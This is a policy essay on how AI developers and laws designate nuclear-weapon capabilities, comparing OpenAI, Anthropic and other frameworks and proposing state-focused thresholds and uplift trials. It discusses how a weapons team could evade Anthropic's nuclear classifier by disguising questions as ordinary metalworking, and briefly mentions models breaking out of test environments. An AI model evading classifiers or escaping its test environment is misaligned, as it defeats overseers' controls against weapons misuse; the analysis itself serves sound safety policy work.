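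| Criterion | What it requires | OpenAI's remarks on nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from advanced AI to severe harm | Access to fissile material and specialised equipment is a significant physical barrier |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones |
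| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve, as described, with the tools of 2021 | None directly |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly remedy | None directly |

OpenAI did not say which of the criteria nuclear weapons fail, but its clearest objection is about measurement. It accepted that basic information about weapon design is public, but said that the expertise needed to make a working weapon is considerable and classified. The company's testers cannot easily check whether a model has that expertise. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described tracked categories as areas where the company has mature evaluations. A large risk can therefore stay off the list because the tests for it are immature.

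The physical barriers make severe harm less plausible when the user is a terrorist, but they matter less when the user is a state that already has fissile material. The "net new" criterion is also harder to apply to states. Many governments could have built a bomb in 2021 given enough time and money, so a bomb built with AI would not be new in itself. But OpenAI's wording lets an outcome count as new because of its scale, its cost or the actor who achieves it, which could cover a government that used AI to build a weapon much more cheaply than it could have before.

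OpenAI defined the nuclear part of the research category as the ability to make it possible, or much quicker, for someone to develop or obtain a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". The definition named no actor, and its wording fits both a government speeding up a hidden weapons programme and a terrorist group gaining access to a weapon or material. If OpenAI applied it literally, the condition about detection would exclude a state that openly rushed to build a bomb.

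OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is much more specific about the user. A model reaches the high level if it gives meaningful help in creating known threats to novices, defined as people with a basic technical background in the subject. The company describes the resulting danger as more terrorist attacks by non-state actors. Help to experts counts only at the critical level, which a model reaches if it helps them develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the engineering work without human intervention.

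OpenAI also treats the two kinds of category differently. It measures tracked capabilities before each major release and requires strong model safeguards before it releases a model at the high level. For nuclear capabilities, it promised to develop threat models and better tests, share summaries where feasible, and strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model proved dangerous. It did not set a capability level at which it would strengthen them.

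OpenAI still restricts some nuclear help. It builds its models to refuse high-risk questions about making weapons and tests how well they do so. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent critic, complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company had downgraded or excluded important risks, but he was content with narrowing CBRN to biological and chemical weapons.

### OpenAI's framework for the law

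Nuclear weapons became prominent again in OpenAI's policies in May 2026, when the company published a second document explaining how it meets new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and it lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as one of four kinds of systemic risk. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach.

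The document defines severe harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or at least about a billion dollars of property damage in a single incident. A nuclear explosion in a city would easily meet both definitions. The difference matters more for a radiological weapon, which might cause a billion dollars of contamination without killing thousands of people.

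OpenAI sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers, none of which mentions nuclear weapons by name. The first tier covers models that add little to public information or give experts minor help. The second covers models that enable novices to create known biological or chemical threats. The third covers models that enable experts to develop a new threat, such as a dangerous biological agent, and models that can carry out the full cycle of making a biological threat.

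The first tier's wording matters for states because OpenAI's examples include models that help with common faults and give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, which could save a capable nuclear team time. The document has no higher tier that clearly covers more help of this kind. OpenAI repeats its earlier reasons about physical barriers and classified information and says it will keep developing nuclear threat models. The company has named the risk, as the laws require, but has not said how capable a model must be before its nuclear help becomes unacceptable.

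OpenAI may soon change its main framework. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the policy because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the decision with Astra, a model that had come close to the critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model critical under the existing framework. A November post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), described further changes, including the use of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or release. The pressure for a rewrite came from hacking and from models that break out of their test environments, so the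 rewrite need not lead to a new nuclear threshold.

### Anthropic's threshold for state programmes

Two weeks before OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a research category, Anthropic took the opposite course. On 31 March 2025, it added a threshold for help to state programmes in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic (2026) says in its history of the policy that the addition clarified which capabilities would need protection beyond its existing plans.

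Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a threshold called CBRN-4, which a model would cross if it could "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". Anthropic's examples of such uplift are designing new weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers.

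This describes a partly equipped state quite well. Pakistan in the 1970s had moderate resources and some experts, and a model that corrected its stolen centrifuge plans would have accelerated an existing process. But Anthropic applied the same threshold to all four kinds of weapon and did not say what "substantially" would mean for a nuclear programme or how much time a model would have to save.

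A model reached the lower threshold, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a CBRN weapon. Anthropic was concerned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause such damage. Crossing the threshold required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), meant to prevent misuse and to stop non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights.

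Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for models that could help state programmes, but had not yet fully defined that standard. Elsewhere in the policy, it described ASL-4 security as protection against theft by state-level attackers. That level of security made sense, because a government that might gain from a model may also be able to steal it. The threshold was therefore a serious attempt to address states, but Anthropic replaced it before publishing the full safeguards.

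### What became of nuclear weapons in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Both weapons thresholds in the new version, 3.0 (2026), concern only chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold still covers people with basic technical backgrounds. The higher one no longer mentions states, but gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the people a model might help. Such a team could work for a government or be a private group.

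Anthropic does not explain, in either the policy's changelog or its own version history, why nuclear and radiological weapons no longer appear. One possible reason is that the company defines catastrophic risk as the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A single crude nuclear weapon might fall below that standard, though the spread of nuclear weapons to several new states might not. Another reason could be that nuclear capabilities are difficult to test outside government.

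Anthropic changed the higher threshold again in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. The company has in mind a team with millions of dollars and scientists with recent doctorates from leading programmes, which could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The threshold does not cover nuclear weapons, although Iran's engineers had a similar need for expertise when they hired a former Soviet weapons scientist.

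Another part of the policy covers automated research, but a model could become very useful to nuclear engineers without meeting its threshold. Anthropic says that models that automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier teams in fields such as weapons development could threaten international security. It recommends that developers of such models show that no user, including one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic tests for this capability only in AI research, and it will consider the threshold met only if models replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

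The rewrite also changed what a threshold commits Anthropic to do. The company now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. Even if Anthropic restored the nuclear threshold in the same form, the threshold might commit the company to less than it did in 2025.

Anthropic still addresses nuclear risk in some of its work. Its main policy leaves legal definitions of catastrophic risk, such as California's, to separate compliance documents. In December 2025, the company published one for the Californian law, and that document covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Like OpenAI, Anthropic now deals with nuclear weapons more explicitly in a document written for regulators than in its main policy.

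### Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta

Other developers mostly treat nuclear weapons as one part of CBRN or leave them out. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, covered only biological weapons. The February 2025 version widened the category to CBRN, and its threshold was significant help to an actor with few resources in causing mass casualties. The September 2025 version refers to actors with low to medium resources, which might include a small state programme, though the framework does not mention one.

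Amazon's framework of February 2025 also covers all four kinds of weapon. Its threshold is expert-level instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one. This threshold is almost impossible to meet for nuclear weapons, because instruction cannot supply the fissile material. A literal reading would exclude both amateurs, who have no fissile material, and government scientists, who are already experts.

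Meta's framework, published the same month, set thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons but not for nuclear weapons. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly informed its own five criteria, so the two companies did not reach their similar results entirely independently. OpenAI's research category is unusual because it defines nuclear and radiological capabilities separately, though it sets no threshold for them.

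### A nuclear classifier and government testing

A developer can restrict help with nuclear weapons without setting a nuclear threshold. The best-known example is the classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and announced in August 2025. Anthropic later dropped nuclear weapons from its thresholds, but this did not affect whether a classifier could work.

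The agency had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024. Both sides needed a way to use the agency's expertise without revealing secret information, so after about a year the agency drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The list was less sensitive than the knowledge behind it, so Anthropic's engineers could use it to build the classifier.

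Anthropic then wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and compared the classifier's decisions with the expected labels. It used artificial prompts partly to avoid sharing its users' conversations with a government agency. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic called these results preliminary.

The classifier raised no false alarms in a small test, but it could still raise some in wider use. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the test prompts were harmless. Even with no errors among them, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3 percent. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear energy, history or medicine would produce 30,000 false alarms. Anthropic did find some false alarms once the classifier was in use. When news from the Middle East led more people to ask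 about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some of their conversations, and a further check that looked at several conversations together identified them as harmless.

The detection rate is more impressive against a user who needs sustained help. If each harmful question had an independent 5.2 percent chance of escaping notice, three in a row would escape only about once in 7,000 attempts. But the chances would not be independent for a weapons team that knew how to disguise its work. If the team presented a problem as ordinary metalworking, the classifier might miss every question for the same reason. An artificial test set cannot measure how often this would happen, because its writers already knew which prompts they meant to be harmful.

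Heidy Khlaaf's doubts about what models can learn without secret data apply to this project too. She adds that if government specialists tested a model that had never learned sensitive information, its weak answers do not show that their questions were comprehensive, so a classifier based partly on those tests might miss important risks. She also questions whether lightly regulated companies should have access to sensitive national security information. Her objections are a sound warning about what the test results prove, but a less convincing argument against using the classifier at all, since the agency's specialists could also draw on what they knew before testing the models.

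The government has also tried to make such tests routine. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden instructed the Department of Energy, acting mainly through the NNSA, to develop rapid tests of whether AI models increase nuclear and radiological risks, using classified information where necessary. Access to that information could overcome OpenAI's main difficulty in measuring these risks, which also led the Frontier Model Forum's workshops to leave out weapons development. OpenAI said it would work with American national security officials on how best to assess the risks, but the public may learn as little from those assessments as it has from Anthropic's. The officials who run such tests are also more likely to worry about a model that helps Iran than about one that improves the American arsenal.

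### What the laws cover

Two sets of rules now require large developers to consider nuclear risk, whatever their own policies say. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the binding AI Act. The code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate.

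The code defines this risk as enabling CBRN attacks or accidents, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from a weapon's design to its use. OpenAI adopted almost the same wording in its governance framework. Lower barriers mainly help newcomers, while greater impact could also apply to actors that are already capable. A government could be a "malicious actor", but the code does not specify whether a state that builds a bomb to deter its enemies would count. The AI Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it is poorly suited to controlling what governments do with their own models.

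California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute is by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

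This definition is not limited to particular actors, so it covers expert-level help to a foreign weapons programme at least as clearly as help to a terrorist. The requirement of a single incident fits states less well, because a new nuclear arsenal might start a regional arms race without any explosion. Only the danger that someone eventually used a weapon would count under the law. The law also exempts lawful activity by the US government and excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, which would remove many of the textbook answers that attract attention in chatbot tests.

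The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, to follow it, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Violations carry penalties of up to a million dollars each. The law does not forbid a company to release a model with dangerous nuclear capabilities, so a company that wrote a weak nuclear section and followed it might comply. The law's main effect so far has been to keep nuclear weapons in the documents of some developers that would otherwise have had little reason to mention them.

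### The classifications compared

The table shows the position under each text. The entries for developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic refer to the 2025 versions.

| Developer or law | Status of nuclear weapons | Actor named | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Part of a tracked CBRN category | Experts at the medium level; people with basic training at the high level | No release at the high level or above |
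| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Research category | None | Stronger model safeguards, after consulting the US government |
| OpenAI, legal framework of 2026 | Named as a systemic risk, with no nuclear threshold | Malicious actors | Further work on threat models |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Part of both CBRN thresholds | People with basic technical backgrounds; moderately resourced state programmes | ASL-3 for the first; ASL-4 expected for the second |
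| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Not in the weapons thresholds, but covered in a separate legal document | None for nuclear | No nuclear trigger in the main policy |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a CBRN threshold | Actors with low to medium resources | Stronger security and limits on release |
| Amazon | Part of a CBRN threshold | People who are not experts | No release without adequate safeguards |
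| Meta | No threshold | None | None specific to nuclear |
| EU code of practice | Part of a CBRN systemic risk | Malicious actors | Developers must assess and mitigate the risk |
| California's law | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | None | Developers must publish and follow a framework |

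## How should a model's nuclear capabilities be designated if states are the main concern?

Anthropic's threshold for state weapons programmes lasted less than a year. Whether developers should bring back something like it depends on what a designation can achieve. A designation is a developer's or regulator's decision to treat a capability as dangerous, which triggers set evaluations and model safeguards. A developer could give nuclear capabilities no designation, one aimed at terrorists and other non-state actors, or one aimed at state programmes, or it could leave the judgement to governments with the classified knowledge. The choice depends partly on whether helping a state build a bomb is a harm that a threshold should prevent.

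### Is a new nuclear-armed state a catastrophe?

Developers and lawmakers mostly define catastrophe by deaths and damage. A terrorist bomb is easy to classify by that standard, because a group that built one would probably try to set it off. A state's bomb is harder to classify, because ten states have built nuclear weapons but only the United States has used them in war.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that more nuclear-armed states could make the world safer. He reasoned that states start wars carelessly when they expect to win with few losses, as Britain and France did against Russia in the 1850s. Nuclear weapons, he thought, make the possible losses so large and obvious that leaders become cautious, and he gave the Cuban missile crisis as his example. He added that a threatened country without nuclear weapons might face a ruinous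 arms race and repeated conventional wars instead. If he was right, an AI model that helped such a country build a bomb might save lives on balance.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied in a 1995 book with Waltz, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He explained that deterrence is stable only if nobody attacks a new nuclear state while it is still building its weapons, the finished weapons can survive a surprise attack, and nobody sets one off by accident or without permission. Waltz expected governments to meet these conditions because it is in their interest. Sagan answered that military organisations run the weapons, and that large organisations follow routines and pursue their own goals. He expected officers to favour preventive war more than civilians do, partly because they are trained to concentrate on defeating the enemy and leave the aftermath to politicians.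 Many of the states likely to seek weapons also have weak civilian control over their armed forces.

Iran's recent history supports Sagan over Waltz on the risk of preventive war. Waltz thought such attacks unlikely, since an attacker that did not destroy its rival's nuclear potential would have to strike again or occupy the country. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. One round of bombing was indeed not enough, but the prospect of repeating it did not deter them. A weapons programme can therefore contribute to a war before any weapon exists, and a definition of harm that counts only nuclear explosions would miss the deaths in that war.

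The Arms Control Wonk blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan an unfair fight, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. This is a good reason for caution, but it leaves out the wars that deterrence may have prevented, which nobody can count. *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimbala, 2017) adds that theories like Waltz's omit important parts of the problem, and that several regional nuclear rivalries may be harder to manage than the Cold War was.

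Waltz's argument also depends on nuclear weapons spreading slowly. He preferred gradual spread to none, and also to rapid spread, because states need time to learn to live with the weapons. When he wrote, seven states had acquired them in 35 years, and the total today is only nine. AI would undermine his argument if it shortened several programmes at once, but not if it only saved one country a few months.

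An AI model that makes a nuclear weapon possible can add many more expected deaths than one that only helps a state build it sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new nuclear-armed state adds a 0.1 percent chance each year of a nuclear attack that kills 100,000 people. Over 50 years, the chance of an attack is about 5 percent, and the expected number of deaths is about 4,900. If the model made the weapon possible, a share of all those deaths would be attributable to it. If it only brought the weapon forward by a year, it would add one year of risk, or about 100 expected deaths. Most of the help that AI seems able to give capable states has this smaller effect, unless the shorter timetable persuades a government to start or lets it finish before others can stop it.

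A developer does not have to state every threshold in deaths. OpenAI designates hacking capabilities partly because they might upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. It could similarly designate a capability that gives a nuclear weapons programme a significant lead over inspectors and foreign governments. A new nuclear-armed state is probably serious enough to justify this, even if Waltz is right about some cases, because any war it fought could be so destructive and because South Africa is the only state to have given up weapons it built.

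### Four ways to handle the capability

Having no nuclear designation makes the most sense if a developer's decisions hardly affect who gets the bomb. Terrorists lack fissile material, and a government can run an open-weight model that no developer controls. In their nuclear chapter, "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", Bajema and Zarka stress that greater capability does not lead to a weapon unless a government wants one. Other governments can influence whether it does. Waltz thought a credible American security guarantee was the strongest means of persuading a country to do without nuclear weapons, and no AI company can offer one. But a developer with no designation has not promised to look for the capability, so it might learn that its model was useful to weapons engineers only after some of them had used it.

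A designation aimed at non-state actors suits developers' existing tools, since refusals and classifiers work best against individuals. Developers can also test a model with novices, much as they do for biological weapons. However, a model might receive the designation for clearly explaining public bomb physics to a student who has no fissile material, while a model that saved a state's weapons programme a year of work might not.

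A threshold for state programmes would direct attention to the users who could do most with the help. It would also give a developer reason to invest in protections against governments, such as checks for front companies and tight control of models trained on secret or proprietary engineering data. But the developer would have to decide which governments the threshold covered. Covering all of them would prevent it from supplying the American weapons laboratories, and covering only hostile ones would mean making foreign policy. The developer would also need a position on help that makes existing weapons safer. Sagan favoured sharing technology that only improves the safety and security of new arsenals, but he warned that sharing it could backfire if it encouraged a state to keep large forces on high alert.

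Governments with nuclear weapons know which mistakes delay a programme, so they can best judge whether a model helps people avoid them. The United States already has some arrangements for government testing of models. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers give it versions with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allow tests in classified settings. The government has said its tests will focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so nuclear questions would presumably remain with the NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency.

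Leaving everything to governments would make the judgement hard to check. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the testing framework the White House finalised by early August 2026 is voluntary and confidential. Neither the government nor the companies has to publish results, or even say whether a company took part. Closer cooperation also creates security risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that ties between AI companies and the national laboratories make theft more damaging and give hackers more places to attack.

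### When a designation is worth its cost

A developer has to decide whether to designate a capability without knowing if it is dangerous. The decision depends partly on how much harm each possible error would do. Suppose, for illustration, that designating a harmless capability does 1 unit of harm through delays, lost customers and refused civilian questions, while failing to designate a dangerous one does 100. Suppose also that the model safeguards, once in place, prevent all the harm from a dangerous capability.

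If p is the probability that the capability is dangerous, designation on average saves 100 × p and wastes 1 × (1 − p). These are equal when p is 1/101, so designation is worthwhile when p is above about 1 percent.

If the model safeguards would stop only a tenth of the harm, designation saves 10 × p instead. The break-even point rises to 1/11, or about 9 percent. In general:

break-even chance = 1 / (1 + L × s)

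Here L is how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, and s is the share of the harm that the model's safeguards prevent.

| Cost of a missed danger (false alarm = 1) | Share of harm prevented | Designation pays if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 1% |
| 100 | A tenth | 9% |
| 100 | A hundredth | 50% |
| 1,000 | A tenth | 1% |
| 1,000 | A hundredth | 9% |

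If states are the main concern, missing a dangerous capability does more harm, because a state with fissile material can turn advice into a weapon, while a terrorist group without any cannot. But restricting the model prevents a smaller share of that harm, because the state can use an open-weight model instead. If the harm were ten times greater and the share prevented ten times smaller, the break-even point would stay the same. Nobody has measured either quantity, so we don't know which effect is larger.

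False alarms would probably also do more harm. Few people suffer if a chatbot refuses a novice's questions about bomb design, but a weapons programme's questions about metals and machinery look like a manufacturer's, so refusing them would also mean refusing manufacturers. If this made each false alarm three times as harmful, the 9 percent in the example would rise to about 23 percent.

The right threshold therefore depends largely on what a designation triggers. Broad refusals on industrial topics are costly and do little against a government, so a developer would need strong evidence before imposing them. Further testing and a confidential warning to a government cost far less. If they cost a hundredth of a unit and prevented only a hundredth of the harm, they would still be worthwhile at a probability of danger of about 1 percent. This favours a state threshold with at least two levels,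 where modest suspicion leads to better tests and only a demonstrated effect leads to restrictions.

### What an evaluation would have to measure

A threshold for states should be based on how much time a model saves a competent team. Evaluators learn little about this from grading the model's answers to a novice.

OpenAI already uses thresholds of this kind for AI self-improvement. It defines the high level as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The critical level includes achieving a typical improvement between generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Both definitions concern how much faster skilled people work. A model might cross a similar nuclear threshold if it enables qualified engineers without weapons experience to complete a set of relevant engineering tasks in half the usual time.

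To test this, a developer could recruit teams of good engineers who are new to the task, like those in a partly equipped state, and randomly assign each team to work without AI, with the best open-weight model, or with the new closed model. All teams would have textbooks, search engines and the same workshop. The testers would record how long each team took to produce something that worked, how many attempts it needed, and how much time it lost to wrong diagnoses.

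The group with the open-weight model matters most for judging what a developer can achieve by restricting its own model. Suppose the teams took an average of 20 weeks without AI, 16 weeks with the open-weight model and 15 weeks with the closed one. AI would then have saved five weeks, but keeping a state away from the closed model would delay it by only one week. A trial without the open-weight group would show only the five-week saving, which could make a restriction look much more useful than it is.

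The trial would have to be large to detect a modest effect. If similar teams' completion times typically differ from the average by about a quarter, testers would need about 26 teams per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in time. With four engineers per team, three groups of that size would need more than 300 people. About six teams per group would be enough to detect a halving of the time, so a developer that set its threshold at a large effect could afford to test for it.

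Testers should also give the teams as much help from the model as a real programme could get. OpenAI already tests tracked capabilities with the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that hardly ever refuses. If it plans to publish a model's weights, its policy suggests training the model further as part of the test. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower limit on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to use it. A test of nuclear capabilities should let the teams train the model on their own records, since a government could do this with an open-weight or stolen model.

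Testers still have to convert time saved on one task into time saved on the whole programme. If fault-finding takes up 30 percent of a programme's remaining 24 months and a model cuts it by a third, the programme finishes at most 2.4 months sooner, and no sooner if it is waiting for fissile material. Testers would need to know which tasks hold up a programme. They can get a rough idea from the historical record, but governments with nuclear weapons know more.

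NNSA (2026), the American nuclear weapons agency, announced a proof-of-concept flight test vehicle called Aires Tide, which it developed with AI, powerful computers and 3-D printing. It said the project went from design to flight testing much faster than usual and at lower cost. The claim is relevant because it concerns experts working faster, but the announcement covers the three technologies together, and there was no comparison team without AI.

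A trial that takes months cannot be run before every release. The June 2026 executive order on AI testing asks companies to give the government access up to 30 days before a launch. One option is to run the long trial occasionally and quick automated engineering tests in between. This would work only if the trial shows that a model's score on the quick tests predicts how much time the model saves.

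### Testing under secrecy law

American law makes it difficult for a company to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons directly. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* how this "born secret" rule could apply to AI. Anyone who communicates such information with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, risks a fine or prison. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance.

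In 1979, the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public material and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction with some apprehension. A language model combines public information in much the same way, so Zhang and Henderson think a developer could well be liable for what its model writes. They suggest that even the weights of an open-weight model might be "born secret" if users could retrieve such information from them, whereas for a closed model with good filters, perhaps only the outputs would be.

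This interpretation relies on a preliminary ruling that does not bind other courts, and a careful test is not an attempt to injure anyone. But the uncertainty alone gives a company reason to avoid the most informative questions. If a tester got a model to produce a correct and unpublished design, the tester might have created secret information. Company staff without a security clearance could not confirm that the design was correct. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar difficulty with the security of nuclear facilities, where developers who cannot see realistic threat information struggle to work out how harm might happen, design tests for it, and decide what level of capability is too dangerous.

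Unclassified engineering tasks avoid much of this problem. Testers could ask teams to find the fault in an unfamiliar industrial machine, move a civilian chemical process from a pilot plant to full production, or correct a simulation using only a few measurements. Each of these non-weapons tasks involves a difficulty that has slowed nuclear programmes. But nobody outside government can tell how closely success at them tracks success in weapons work. A model might be excellent at finding machine faults but useless on the two or three problems that stop most weapons teams.

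Cleared government specialists could test the same models on the civilian tasks and on a few real weapons problems, then tell developers, without having to explain why, which civilian tasks predict the classified results. The NNSA began its tests of Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment, which the company believed was a first for a leading model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency has already shared guidance in a similar way, by giving Anthropic a list of warning signs for its classifier.

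Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure that smaller developers can use, because private conversations may work for a few large companies but not for everyone. They would also test AI systems that do research on their own and might use tools to reconstruct secrets. Published thresholds would reduce some of the secrecy in the current White House framework, even if the results stayed classified, but they would not bind foreign developers.

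### Keeping the cheap precaution against terrorists

Focusing on states could lead developers to neglect terrorists. Even if a group is very unlikely to obtain fissile material, a bomb would do enormous harm, and developers lose little by refusing to help build one. Anthropic has offered its approach, which uses a classifier, to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, so they could build on it. The classifier caught test questions from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

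This is a good argument for keeping refusals and classifiers. In the formula above, if a measure does little harm, a missed danger is much worse by comparison. If a missed danger did 100,000 times as much harm as the refusals, and the refusals prevented half of that harm, they would be justified once the danger was more than about 0.002 percent likely. The answer could change if developers made refusals so broad that they obstructed nuclear engineering students and doctors, but narrow refusals on weapons are unlikely to do this.

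The case for spending scarce expert time on tests with novices is much weaker. Whatever the results, a group without nuclear material would still lack it, and the specialists who run the tests could be working with competent teams instead. Tests on theft and sabotage would be more useful for assessing the risk from terrorists.

A company that removes nuclear weapons from its thresholds has no written commitment to keep its nuclear refusals, and it might later weaken them to save money or reduce complaints. In its published policy, it could commit to a minimum level of refusals for everyone, separate from any threshold for states, and report each year whether the refusals still work.
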